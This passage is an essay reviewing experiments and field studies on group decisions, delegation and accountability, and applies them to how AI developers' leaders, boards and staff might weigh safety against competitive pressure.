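Advisers seem to matter in real decisions with much higher stakes. Kertzer and his co-authors (2022) assembled 2,881 foreign-policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of 1,073 decision-makers was, and argue that the advisers' attitudes to force shaped what the country did. However, a president who already wants to fight may choose hawkish advisers, which makes it hard to tell whether the advisers made a difference. The same problem arises when a chief executive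 picks her own safety committee.

### Biases that survive discussion

Kertzer also ran three large experiments with Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne on whether groups correct individuals' errors of judgement in international conflicts. They studied three biases that tend to make people more hawkish. People think less of a proposal if an enemy makes it, they assume that an enemy's harmful acts are deliberate, and they take bigger gambles to avoid a loss than to secure a gain.

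The bias about losses is the closest to a developer's decision about risk. Suppose a company that has fallen behind can either accept a certain loss of $20 million or release a system early, with a one in four chance of losing $100 million and otherwise losing nothing. The early release loses $25 million on average, so the company should accept the certain loss. Many people would still take the gamble because it offers a chance of losing nothing.

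In the experiments, groups of equals and groups with a leader were both about as biased as individuals. Diverse groups did no better than uniform ones and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Wayne says the work challenges the idea that groups are a panacea for bad decisions. Kertzer adds that group deliberation would probably not have made Vladimir Putin more careful after his invasion of Ukraine went worse than he had expected.

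Groups reason better than individuals in the guessing game, but in that game one member can prove to the others that a lower number is more likely to win. A member who thinks the group has misread an enemy's motives cannot prove it. The same is often true of decisions about AI safety, since nobody can calculate the chance that a new system will cause a disaster, and a worried director may be unable to show that her estimate is better than anyone else's.

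The participants in these experiments were not officials, and the scenarios concerned foreign policy. Still, a developer that regards second place as a loss is in the kind of situation where individuals gamble too much, and these results provide no evidence that a committee would gamble less than a founder.

### Powerful chief executives and extreme results

Even if groups are no wiser on average, they may avoid the most extreme decisions. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modelled organisations in which people make honest mistakes when they judge a project. Suppose three directors would each approve 80 per cent of safe systems and 30 per cent of dangerous ones, and make their mistakes independently. The table shows how often they would release each kind of system under different rules.

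| | Chance of releasing a safe system | Chance of releasing a dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| **One director decides** | 80% | 30% |
| **All three must approve** | 51% | 3% |
| **A majority must approve** | 90% | 22% |
| **Any one can release it alone** | 99% | 66% |

The same three people can therefore be far more or far less careful than one of them alone, depending on the decision rule. Requiring all three to approve blocks nearly all the dangerous systems, but also about half of the safe ones.

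Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, tested a related prediction from this theory. If a chief executive has to compromise with colleagues, the company should make fewer very good and very bad decisions, so its results should vary less. They examined 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. They treated a chief executive as more powerful if he had founded the company, was the only executive on its board, or was chairman and nobody else was president or chief operating officer.

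They then measured how far each company's monthly stock return was from the return predicted from the whole market's movement. The average distance was 6.5 percentage points. It was about 1.2 points (18 per cent) larger when a founder was in charge and 0.3 points (5 per cent) larger when the chief executive was the only executive on the board, after controls for the company's age, size, debt and industry. The concentration of titles made no statistically significant difference. Only the result for founders also held clearly for profits and for market value relative to assets.

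A simpler comparison gives a larger difference. Long-run returns were twice as spread out among the fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives as among the fifth with the least powerful, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.7 per cent a month. The companies with the most powerful chief executives included both the best and the worst performers. Founders did better on average than other chief executives, so the wider spread doesn't mean that powerful leaders are bad for shareholders.

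Cheng similarly reported in 2008 that companies with larger boards have less variable performance. Bär, Kempf and Ruenzi found in 2011 that mutual funds run by teams made less extreme investments and had fewer very good or very bad results than funds run by one manager.

None of these researchers could assign leaders or teams at random, so other explanations are possible. Volatile businesses may need a strong leader, and a bold founder may refuse to share power. Adams and colleagues also chose companies that were in the Fortune 500 in 1998. A company still run by its founder has usually grown very fast to get there, so the sample leaves out founders whose gambles failed. Adams and colleagues argue that losing the worst results should make the effect harder to detect, and they conclude from further tests that the data are consistent with power causing variability. But a sample of founders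 who gambled and won could also make founders look more unusual than they are.

Group polarisation would push companies run by groups towards extremes, so the spread of returns among companies is relevant to it. Adams and colleagues mention polarisation but say it is unclear whether it affects their tests, because psychologists measure risk differently. They also cite earlier experiments in which a group's judgement was the average of its members' judgements.

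Averaging and polarisation can both occur, and which is stronger depends on how alike the members are. If individual ratings on the scale from −5 to +5 had a standard deviation of 2, the averages of random groups of five people would have a standard deviation of 0.9. If discussion then moved each average two-thirds further from zero, as it did for the two boards above, the standard deviation would rise to 1.5, so groups would still be less extreme than individuals. But if the members of each group were alike enough for their ratings to have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the averages would be 1.5 before discussion and 2.6 after it, so a board of similar people could be more extreme than a founder.

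For AI developers, how much companies differ in caution may matter more than how cautious they are on average. If any one company could cause a disaster that harms everyone, most of the danger comes from the least careful one. If founders differ more in their attitudes to risk than boards do, five founders are more likely to include a reckless one than five boards are, even if the average founder is as careful as the average board. The five founders are also more likely to include an unusually cautious one, but that founder's caution would not protect anyone from a disaster at another company.

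Powerful leaders may also control what other people find out. The Irish Times' *Beware of powerful CEOs* reports a later paper's finding that companies with powerful chief executives are more likely to have a sudden stock price crash. One suggested reason is that these executives hold back bad news, which then comes out all at once. A safety problem that a chief executive hides from the board would be dangerous for the same reason, although stock prices are only very indirect evidence about safety problems.

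### When no single choice seems to matter

Companies bear the variation in their own returns, but a careless release can also hurt people who had no part in the decision. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) studied how being in a group affects people's willingness to cause such harm. A person is "pivotal" if their choice changes the outcome. Falk and colleagues suspected that people behave worse when they think the harm will happen whatever they do.

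The participants were 252 people, mostly students, in Bonn. Those who decided alone could either save a healthy mouse or take 10 euros and have it gassed. The others were in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Each member privately chose whether to save the mice or take 10 euros and have them killed, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, though participants learned this only afterwards.

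Of those in groups, 58.6 per cent chose the money, compared with 46.0 per cent of those deciding alone (p = 0.04). This difference of 12.6 percentage points is the evidence that groups change behaviour. Every group lost all its mice, but the rule explains most of that result. If people in groups had behaved exactly like those deciding alone, at least one person would still have taken the money in more than 99 per cent of groups.

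Falk and colleagues explain this with a calculation. Suppose the death of eight mice would trouble someone as much as losing 40 euros. If she is sure everyone else will spare them, refusing the money costs her 10 euros and prevents a loss of 40, so she refuses. If she thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that everyone else will refuse, refusing is worth only 4 euros to her, so she takes the money. Doubts like hers can also spread, because once people expect a few members to take the money, those with slightly stronger scruples take it too, which gives the rest even less reason to refuse.

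Participants' beliefs fit this account. Those who thought they were less likely to be pivotal took the money more often. About 18 per cent of those who thought they had no chance of saving the mice still refused it, which suggests that a minority follow a rule against killing whatever the result. Participants reported these beliefs after they had chosen, so some may have reported beliefs that excused their choice.

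Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer in place of the mice. People deciding alone could take 10 euros or have 15 euros donated to the charity. In groups of eight, the charity got 120 euros only if nobody took the money. Some groups decided simultaneously, and in others the members chose one after another, knowing what earlier members had done. Participants did not know in advance that there would be a second round. The table shows how many took the money. Observers with nothing at stake were about as optimistic as the participants about the chance that one participant's choice would decide whether the charity got the money, so participants probably didn't form their beliefs as excuses for taking it.

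| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding alone** | 40% | about 40% |
| **In a group, all at once** | 58% | 71% |
| **In a group, one after another** | 72% | 86% |
| **First to choose in a group** | 43% | 77% |

Experience made people in groups more selfish but hardly affected those who decided alone. In the first round, the people who chose first behaved much like people deciding alone, perhaps because they hoped to set an example. Seventeen of the 30 left the donation intact, but only two of those donations survived the seven choices that followed. Most people who went first took the money the next time. In the first round, about 95 per cent of all those who chose in sequence took the money if someone had already destroyed the donation, compared with about a third if it was still intact.

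The members of these groups did not discuss anything or vote. Each acted separately and could cause the harm alone. The closest parallel in AI may therefore be several developers, any of which could release a dangerous system, rather than the directors of one developer. If so, rivalry weakens the sense of responsibility. A founder who decides alone but has five competitors can tell herself that someone else will build the system anyway, just as a member of a group of eight could. Tan's argument about shared disasters is similar, but it concerns the developer's own losses rather than its sense of responsibility.

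Inside a company, the voting rule determines how much each director's choice matters. If a release requires everyone's approval, each director knows that she can stop it by refusing. On a board of nine that decides by majority, a director has a 27 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote if she thinks each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. If she thinks each is 80 per cent likely to vote for release, the chance is less than 5 per cent. She then has little reason to make enemies by voting against it, and if several directors reason the same way, the board may approve a release that most of them oppose.

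### Asking someone else to do it

A leader can also avoid feeling responsible by handing the decision to another person. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which people repeatedly either divided money between themselves and a powerless recipient or hired an agent to divide it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing.

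This process can produce a selfish decision without anyone asking for one. Suppose a person would feel obliged to give away 2 dollars out of 10. She can hire one of three agents to decide for her, who have previously given away 2, 1 and 0 dollars. If she hires the one who gave nothing, she can keep all 10 dollars without refusing to share. The agent can feel that he is only doing his job, and the other two learn to give less if they want to be hired. Similarly, a board could reduce safety by repeatedly promoting executives who meet their launch dates, without ever telling anyone to skip a test.

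Delegation does not always make people more selfish, though. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let people choose whether to divide the money themselves or pass the decision to an agent. Those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did, perhaps because they wanted to ensure a selfish result. This complicates the comparison between a founder and a hired executive, because founders who keep control are not a random sample of founders.

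Szymczak (2026) ran an experiment in which agents worked for a fixed wage and could also give money to a third party or take it away. The people who hired them set ethically limited targets but could not enforce them. On average, the agents took money from the third party, and those with more generous personalities gave no more than the others. The contract terms affected the agents' behaviour even though they were unenforceable. This suggests that the targets a developer's board sets may matter more than whether it hires kind people, although the experiment involved neither a company nor a physical danger.

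### How a careful staff can run a careless company

The essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (2025) applies similar ideas to AI developers. It argues that for a company that cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, since both reduce its value to zero. Such a company would accept a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world to avoid the certain loss of a fifth of its market. The essay then examines how a company could make this choice even if every employee would prefer the opposite.

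Hiring can lead a company to underestimate risk. Suppose that the true risk is 10 per cent and that five equally well-informed people estimate it at 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 per cent. Their average is correct, but if only the two with estimates below 8 per cent join the company, its staff will put the risk at 4 per cent on average. They could then honestly approve a release that they would oppose if they knew the true risk. This can happen even if the company doesn't screen applicants for their opinions, because the most worried people may never apply. Discussion among the staff could then push their shared opinion further in the same direction, as it does in experiments on group polarisation.

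Promotion can have a similar effect over time. A manager can easily see the value of work that makes a product better, whereas successful safety work may produce nothing visible except a delay. If the company gives more staff and computing power to whoever helps it most in the short run, safety teams will shrink even if nobody decides to neglect safety.

The essay also considers teams that rarely talk to each other. Suppose that recognising a danger requires knowing three facts, and a different team knows each one. Every employee can then reasonably conclude from the available evidence that the system is safe. An employee who does recognise the danger has the problem that Falk and colleagues studied. She can refuse to take part, but if the company will replace her, she may lose her job without preventing anything.

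The essay uses all this to argue that a company of careful people can be careless. It doesn't measure how often any of these things happen, and it acknowledges that life inside an AI company could, on balance, make the company more responsible. Judging the overall effect would also require knowing what these companies would have done with different staff, which nobody can observe.

Some of the best evidence on the page comes from leogao, a commenter at OpenAI. He thinks selective hiring is very real, because many people who fear a catastrophe refuse to join and many who care deeply leave because of the stress. He says most of his colleagues don't take the danger of extinction seriously. He has heard people defend their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't, the same reasoning that Falk and colleagues produced in the laboratory.

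He also partly confirms the argument about promotion. People get more resources for work that is obviously useful to the company, so safety research does better if it also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure. But he doubts that separating teams explains much. Large companies struggle to get their teams to talk to each other at all, and he thinks more communication would worry few people who weren't already worried. If he is right, better internal reporting would solve only a small part of the problem.

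Another commenter makes a more serious objection to the essay, which is that employees may support a risky decision because they think their company would use its power better than whichever company replaced it. In that case nobody has tricked or silenced them, and they may even be right. But the commenter worries that people at many AI companies believe this about their own employer. At most one of these companies can be the most responsible, and the belief gives employees at all of them a reason to keep racing.

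### What departing staff describe

Several people who worked on safety have publicly explained why they left, and their accounts offer an imperfect check on the argument. Jan Leike, who led a team at OpenAI that studied how to control very capable systems, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that products had come to matter more than safety. His account closely fits the argument about resources but fits the one about separated teams less well, since the leaders apparently knew what worried him and gave it less weight than he did.

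Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in the same year, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later said it would not enforce such agreements. Former employees who say nothing may have no complaint, or they may have promised not to make one.

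Leogao's account of why people leave is broadly similar. He knows of only one person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI arguably fired for acting on fears of a catastrophe, and he calls the circumstances complicated. He says most of the others left because they felt unhappy or sidelined. If that is typical, a rule against firing dissenters would help few of them. They would need a way to influence decisions while they still worked there.

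All these accounts come from people who were unhappy enough to leave or willing to write about their employer. An engineer who raised a concern and saw the company fix it has much less reason to publish. Counting resignations therefore can't show how often companies ignore safety concerns, and comparing companies by the number of public complaints could penalise those that let employees speak publicly.

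When worried staff leave, the company they leave can also change. The cautious board in the earlier example rated a release at −4, −3, −2, −1 and +1. If the two most worried members resign and their replacements each rate it at +2, the average moves from −1.8 to +0.4. The three remaining members have not changed their minds, but the group now leans slightly towards release, and discussion is likely to push it further that way.

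## What accountability does to a leader

A founder who controls most of the votes in her company can ignore complaints from its staff and investors, but a hired chief executive who ignores them may lose her job. Whether that threat makes the executive more careful depends on who can punish her and what they consider a bad decision. Accountability to the group means having to answer for a decision to one's own side, such as members, staff or shareholders, while accountability to outsiders means having to answer to others, such as regulators, courts or the public. In experiments, accountability to the group usually makes people compete harder. The evidence on accountability to outsiders is thinner, but most of it suggests that it makes people more careful.

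### Leaders who answer to their own group

Pinter and colleagues ran two experiments comparing group leaders with individuals who played for themselves, in games that gave each side reasons both to cooperate and to compete. In the first, leaders who had to answer to their group competed more than individuals. The second also took account of how prone the players were to guilt. Among highly guilt-prone players, leaders who did not have to answer to their group competed less than leaders who did. They did not differ significantly from individuals, so they showed no significant discontinuity effect.

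Pinter and colleagues think that a leader who must answer to her group feels pressure to benefit it, while an unaccountable leader feels pressure to cooperate with the other side. A conscientious leader may therefore feel guilty about letting down her group in the first case and the other side in the second. This fits the earlier evidence that proneness to guilt has opposite effects on people who play for themselves and people who play for a group.

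A founder whom nobody can dismiss is in a similar position to the unaccountable leaders. The result suggests that such a founder, if she feels guilty about harming strangers, could find it easier to cooperate with a rival than an executive whose board is watching her. It gives no reason to expect the same of a founder with few scruples. When a leader does not answer to her own side, more depends on her character, which may partly explain why companies with powerful founders have both better and worse results than others. Neither experiment involved a safety decision, so extending the results from competition in a game to cutting safety tests is an inference.

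### When teammates will find out

In a 2015 experiment at Southampton, Wildschut and colleagues tested whether accountability affects people in groups differently from people who play for themselves. Each student sat in a cubicle, with two other participants on her side of the laboratory. In the group condition, these two were her teammates and she expected to share her winnings with them, while in the individual condition she played only for herself.

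The researchers told some students in each condition that they would meet the other two on their side afterwards to discuss their decisions. They told the rest that they would leave separately and their decisions would stay anonymous. Each student had a minute to think, a minute to talk to her opponent over a video link and a minute to choose. The meeting never took place, and everyone received 1 pound whatever she chose. The table shows the percentage of students who competed.

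| | Playing for themselves | Playing for a group |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side would learn of the decision** | 14% | 50% |
| **Decision stayed private** | 17% | 26% |

When decisions stayed private, the gap between groups and individuals was 9 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.325). When the students expected to explain themselves to their own side, the gap was 36 points. The difference between the two gaps is statistically significant (p = 0.041). Accountability nearly doubled competition by group members (p = 0.011) and had no detectable effect on individuals (p = 0.745).

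Accountable students who competed seldom took advantage of a trusting opponent. The standard deviation for accountable group members is about as large as it can be for a mean of 50 per cent, which happens only if nearly every pair made matching choices. About half of these pairs cooperated and half competed, so accountability did harm mainly by increasing mutual competition, which leaves both sides worse off.

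The sample size in the paper doesn't match its statistics. Wildschut and colleagues report 236 participants, or 118 pairs, and treat each pair as one observation. But the main tests have 133 degrees of freedom, and adding one for each of the four conditions gives 137 pairs, or 274 people. The later regressions are also consistent with 137 pairs, or 136 where one answer seems to be missing, so the stated 236 is probably the mistake. The discrepancy matters because the result is close to the usual threshold for significance. If the conditions were of equal size, the published means and standard deviations give a p-value for the difference between the gaps of about 0.04 with 137 pairs and about 0.06 with 118.

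When Wildschut and colleagues also ran a regression better suited to yes-or-no choices, the p-value rose to 0.085. The evidence that accountability affects groups and individuals differently is therefore fairly weak. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that accountability makes group members more competitive, because Wildschut, Insko and Gaertner found the same effect in a 2002 experiment, and Pinter and colleagues found it with leaders.

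### What people think their side wants

After the game, the students said which choice they thought the others on their side had wanted them to make. Among group members, 55 per cent of those who were accountable and 50 per cent of those who weren't thought that their side wanted them to compete. Among individuals, the figures were 14 and 22 per cent. Accountability therefore had little effect on what group members believed their teammates wanted, but it did affect how closely they followed those beliefs. Believing that teammates wanted competition raised the estimated rate of competing by 53 percentage points when teammates would find out the choice, and by a statistically insignificant 19 points when the choice was private.

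An injunctive norm is a belief about what others approve of, and a descriptive norm is a belief about what others do. Only the injunctive norm was more strongly linked to behaviour under accountability. Competing was no more strongly linked to distrust or to the wish to beat the opponent. This suggests that the students competed to avoid disappointing their teammates, and that accountability did not make them greedier or more afraid.

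There are two reasons for caution. The students reported these beliefs after choosing, so some may have attributed their own preference to their teammates. Wildschut and colleagues also estimate that the norm explains 18 points of the gap between accountable groups and individuals when they analyse it alone, but only 8 when they include the other motives.

These students made their own choices as ordinary group members, not as leaders, so their behavior is as relevant to an AI developer's staff as to its chief executive. An engineer who wants another week of tests may keep quiet if her colleagues will know who delayed the launch. She might do so even if most of them would welcome the delay, because she is responding to what she thinks they want.

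Research on bargaining suggests that leaders often make this kind of guess. Representatives tend to assume that the people behind them want a tough stance, and those who must answer for the outcome make fewer concessions and reach agreement less often. But Gelfand and Realo found in 1999 that accountability made representatives more cooperative if they had a collectivist outlook, which puts more weight on relationships and shared duties. *The benefits of collective responsibility* similarly argues that people who care about their group's reputation may treat outsiders better. So accountability to a company's staff could increase safety investment if the staff clearly wanted that increase. A survey showing the chief executive that most staff would accept a delay might help more than a general appeal to her conscience.

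A group may also excuse a leader who harms outsiders on its behalf. In experiments about football and netball matches, people judged their own team's captain more favourably for breaking the rules than an ordinary teammate who did the same. They did so only when they thought the captain was serving the group. A board might more readily forgive a chief executive who skips a test to beat a rival than an engineer who skips one out of laziness.

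### Representatives who must avert a common loss

*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) uses a game modelled on climate negotiations. Unlike a prisoner's dilemma, the game includes a disaster that the players can avoid together. In the basic version, six students started with 40 euros each and could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120 euros, half of the group's money, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90 per cent chance they would lose the rest.

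In another version, six representatives each decided for a "country" of three people. The amounts were three times as large, and the other two members of each country watched every contribution. The researchers ran 15 groups of each kind, and 15 more in which 18 students each played for themselves. Each group played the game three times.

In the first game, 9 of 15 six-player groups (60 per cent) reached the target, compared with 5 of 15 groups of representatives (33 per cent). That difference could easily arise by chance, but the representatives also contributed significantly less (p = 0.019). A computer had picked them at random, so voters could not have selected selfish people. Milinski and colleagues think that deciding for others put the representatives in a more competitive frame of mind.

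The countries could then keep their representative or elect another. Representatives who were re-elected after the first game had contributed less than those who were replaced (p = 0.01), but there was no such difference after the second. In 34 of 42 cases, re-elected representatives who had given less than their fair share did so again. Players who had made selfish election pledges mostly voted for selfish candidates, while those who had made fair pledges mostly voted for fair ones.

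Groups of representatives did better with practice. Members who gave at least their fair share made up for the others' shortfall in 4 of the 15 groups in the first game and in 10 in the third. Milinski and colleagues call the selfish players extortioners, because they leave the others to choose between paying extra and probably losing everything. They show mathematically that a player can extort the others by always contributing a fixed fraction of their average contribution in the previous round.

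Suppose an extortioner in a group of six gives half as much as each of the others. To reach 120 euros, the other five must give about 21.80 each and the extortioner 10.90. The five pay because they keep about 18.20 each, which is less than the extortioner's 29.10 but far more than the 4 euros they could expect if they gave nothing and the fund fell short. Milinski and colleagues even conclude that extortion helps prevent the disaster, compared with selfishness that doesn't encourage others to give.

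That conclusion is hard to apply to AI. In the game, a euro counts the same whichever country contributes it. But a careful AI developer can't make up for a careless one if the careless developer's system causes the disaster. It could share its safety research or pay for its rival's tests, but it can't run a longer test on a system it doesn't control. The representatives' low contributions in the first game may be more relevant to AI than their recovery in the third.

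### The lower of two suggestions

The German representatives had to decide for other people, under observation and with elections to come, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019), in *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game*, tested responsibility for others separately from pressure by them. They recruited 224 students at Sogang University in Korea. Decision-makers played in groups of four, each with 120 laboratory dollars, and had to reach a target with their combined contributions. The target was 240 in some rounds, and either 190 or 290 in others. If they fell short, the chance of losing 90 per cent of what remained varied from 55 to 95 per cent.

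In the first condition, each decision-maker played alone. In the second, teams of three elected a delegate, who went to another room and decided for all of them. In the third, the delegate's two teammates sat behind her and each sent her a message suggesting how much to contribute. Team members shared their earnings equally, so a delegate had the same financial incentives as someone playing alone. She could ignore the messages, and she never faced another election.

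Delegation without messages reduced a group's total contribution by 17 dollars, which was not statistically significant. Delegation with messages and an audience reduced it by a statistically significant 51 dollars. Raising the chance of the loss from 55 to 95 per cent increased contributions by 101 dollars, so pressure from teammates offset about half of that increase.

On average, the teammates suggested giving about as much as teammates in the other delegation condition, whose suggestions never reached the delegates, so they were not especially selfish. But the delegates mostly followed the lower of the two suggestions they received. Their contribution was closer to the lower one in 55 per cent of decisions and closer to the higher one in 21 per cent. In 93 of the 192 decisions, at least one teammate suggested giving nothing, and the delegate gave nothing in 63 of those 93.

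İriş and colleagues think the delegates wanted to avoid a particular kind of regret. If a delegate gave generously and the group still fell short, she had wasted her teammates' money against the advice of one of them. Giving little at least spared her that reproach. It was therefore partly a precaution against the other teams giving too little, much as competing in a prisoner's dilemma can be a precaution against a selfish opponent.

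If executives behave like these delegates, the most impatient investor or director will have more influence than the average one. Suppose one director wants six months of testing and another wants none. A chief executive may find it easier to imagine the impatient director's reproaches, because losing customers during a delay is common. But the cautious director could blame her just as much after an accident. The experiment can't show which reproach would worry her more, because nobody in it could be harmed by a product released too early. It also had only eight groups in each condition, and the messages always came with an audience, so either the messages or the audience could have caused the effect.

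In both experiments, representatives answered only to their own side and contributed less than people playing for themselves. An elected leader may still be good at persuading her own side to cooperate. *The influence of indirect democracy and leadership choice on cooperation* reports a laboratory experiment in which a policy increased cooperation more when an elected leader had chosen it than when it came from outside the group. This effect was greatest among people who had originally opposed the policy, and it disappeared when the leader was appointed at random. An elected leader might therefore be well placed to get staff to follow a safety rule, even if she would struggle to make concessions to a rival.

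### Unknown views and judgement of the process

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experimental research on how accountability affects judgement. They concluded that it improves people's thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to know, before they make up their minds, that they will need to justify their decision to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking and want an accurate answer. It should also judge how people reached the decision rather than its outcome.

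People who know what their audience thinks can please it most easily by agreeing. Those who don't know have to prepare for objections from several directions, and may find flaws in their own reasoning as they do. Timing also matters, because people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence. The accountable students at Southampton met the timing condition, because they learned about the discussion before they chose. But more than half of those in groups thought their teammates wanted them to compete, so they may simply have tried to please their audience.

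An outside safety reviewer could come closer to the ideal if she is an expert, the developer can't predict her opinion, and she is involved before executives announce a launch date. But a developer that works with the same reviewer for years will learn what she looks for and may prepare only for that. Changing reviewers from time to time would make them less predictable, although each new one would need time to understand the company's systems.

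Judging the process matters most when disasters are rare. Suppose an executive releases ten systems in a row, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. There is an 82 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong, and a board that looked only at results would then think she had excellent judgement. It might also replace a colleague who delayed the same releases and lost sales. A reviewer who examined the tests could tell the two executives apart before any disaster happened.

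Experiments on failing investments support judging people by how they decide rather than by their results. Simonson and Staw found in 1992 that students who had to justify how they made their decisions put less money into a failing product than those who had to answer for the results. But judging results can work better when feedback is quick. Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2017 on a ten-month forecasting tournament in which they randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew with time.

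A developer gets quick feedback on many ordinary faults, such as a chatbot that invents facts, so a board can judge those by results. It doesn't get feedback on catastrophes in time to use it. If the board judges the process instead, people may learn to produce the right documents without thinking any harder.

Better judgement doesn't necessarily lead to more safety. An executive who thinks carefully may notice that most of the harm would fall on other people, or that holding back would let a rival take the market. Charness and Sutter draw a similar conclusion about groups. Good procedures help an executive understand her own interests, but making those interests favour safety may require something else.

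One way to hold a leader accountable could be to make her face the people she might harm. Wildschut and colleagues describe an experiment by De Cremer, Snyder and Dewitte in which people competed less in a social dilemma if they expected to meet the other players afterwards. An executive can't meet everyone a dangerous system might affect, so courts and regulators have to act on those people's behalf.

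### Bankers who could lose their own property

A court can make a manager pay for the harm she causes. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied how this threat affects risk-taking in *For Richer, for Poorer*, using a change in family law unrelated to banking policy. In the nineteenth century, American states passed laws that allowed married women to keep their own property. Before that, much of what a woman owned became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take it. Bankers who married after such a law therefore had less to lose if their bank failed.

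Suppose a banker and his wife each bring property worth 10,000 dollars to the marriage, and his bank then fails, leaving him personally owing 20,000. His creditors can take everything if the couple married before the law, but the couple keeps her 10,000 if they married after it. Two bankers who run similar banks in the same town and have equally rich wives could therefore face very different losses, depending on when they married.

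Koudijs and colleagues compared banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. Some managers had less personal liability because they had married after a law took effect. Their banks borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. These banks also lost more capital and deposits during the long depression of 1873 to 1878.

Managers who married after a law may have differed from those who married before it in ways besides their liability. For example, they were probably younger on average, and young managers might take more risks regardless of the law. But Koudijs and colleagues found the largest effects among bankers whose liability had fallen the most, which youth alone would not obviously explain. This evidence may be the best available on how accountability to outsiders affects a leader, because it comes from decisions that real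 managers made over many years.

Too much liability could also discourage useful risks. Koudijs and colleagues looked for signs of this among about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the 1870 census. Steam power was a new technology that required a large upfront investment. Firms were more likely to use it in counties with more bank capital, but their use of it did not depend on whether local bank presidents had married before or after a law that affected the presidents' liability. Stricter liability therefore doesn't seem to have kept these firms from getting money for new machines, although a study of one technology can't rule out other harms.

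The case for personal liability at AI developers is weaker than this evidence might suggest. A bank's losses were easy to count, and its depositors and creditors knew whom to blame, whereas the harm from an AI system may be hard to trace to any one decision. Modern executives also usually have insurance, often bought by the developer, that pays many of their legal costs and damages. No executive is rich enough to pay for a catastrophe, and once the possible damage exceeds everything she owns, further damage adds nothing to what a court can take from her. Liability may therefore do more to prevent the accidents that courts and companies survive than to prevent the worst ones.

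### Named managers in British banks

British regulators have tried to make individual managers responsible without waiting for a bank to collapse. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to state in writing which senior manager is responsible for each important part of the business. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulators can punish the manager if they show she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who took sensible precautions but had bad luck should be safe. The regulators therefore judge the manager's process, as Lerner and Tetlock's review would recommend, although they usually begin investigating after something has gone wrong.

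In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, which immediately had serious problems, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer 81,620 pounds. It found that he had not done enough to make sure that the platform's supplier was ready. Releasing a complex AI system is similar, and a manager responsible for testing at an AI developer could also have to show that they had done enough to make sure a launch was ready.

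In the authority's 2020 evaluation of the regime, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said that it was improving individual behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their own regulator that its rules work. The regime also covered every bank from the same date, so there were no similar British banks outside it to compare with. The evaluation gives much weaker evidence about risk than the comparison of New England bankers, whose wedding dates put them under different liability at the same time.

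Naming a responsible manager could reduce the diffusion of responsibility that Falk and colleagues found in groups. She can't tell herself that somebody else will check the system, because she has written responsibility for doing it. But the rule could encourage her to protect herself by collecting signatures and reports that nobody reads. And if the chief executive can still overrule her, the regulator may punish someone who had no power to stop the launch.

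### Several audiences at once

The third column of the table describes effects that researchers have tested or at least asked about. Every entry in the last column is an inference, because nobody has tested how accountability affects safety investment at an AI developer.

| Audience | What it judges | Effect found elsewhere | Inferred effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own group** | How the leader treats a rival | Tested: more competition among students | Lower, unless the group clearly wants safety |
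| **Own group** | How much the leader gives to avert a shared loss | Tested: smaller contributions among students | Lower, especially if some members press for speed |
| **The other side** | How the person treats them | Tested: less competition among individuals | Higher |
| **Informed outsiders with unknown views** | How the leader decides | Tested: more careful thinking in laboratories | Higher, if safety is also in the leader's interest |
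| **Creditors and courts** | Losses | Tested: less risk-taking by nineteenth-century bankers | Higher, up to what the leader can pay |
| **A regulator** | Whether the manager took reasonable steps | Not tested: firms report better behaviour | Probably higher |

A chief executive usually answers to several of these audiences, and some can punish her much sooner and more certainly than others. Suppose dismissal would cost her 10 million dollars and her board is 30 per cent likely to dismiss her if she delays a release. Delay then costs her 3 million on average. If a regulator has a 5 per cent chance of discovering that she skipped the tests, it would need to threaten a penalty worth 60 million to give her an equally strong reason to run them. If the chance of discovery were 50 per cent, a 6 million penalty would be enough, so frequent inspections may do more than very large fines. A rule that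 stopped the board from dismissing her for a justified delay would directly reduce her reason to skip the tests.

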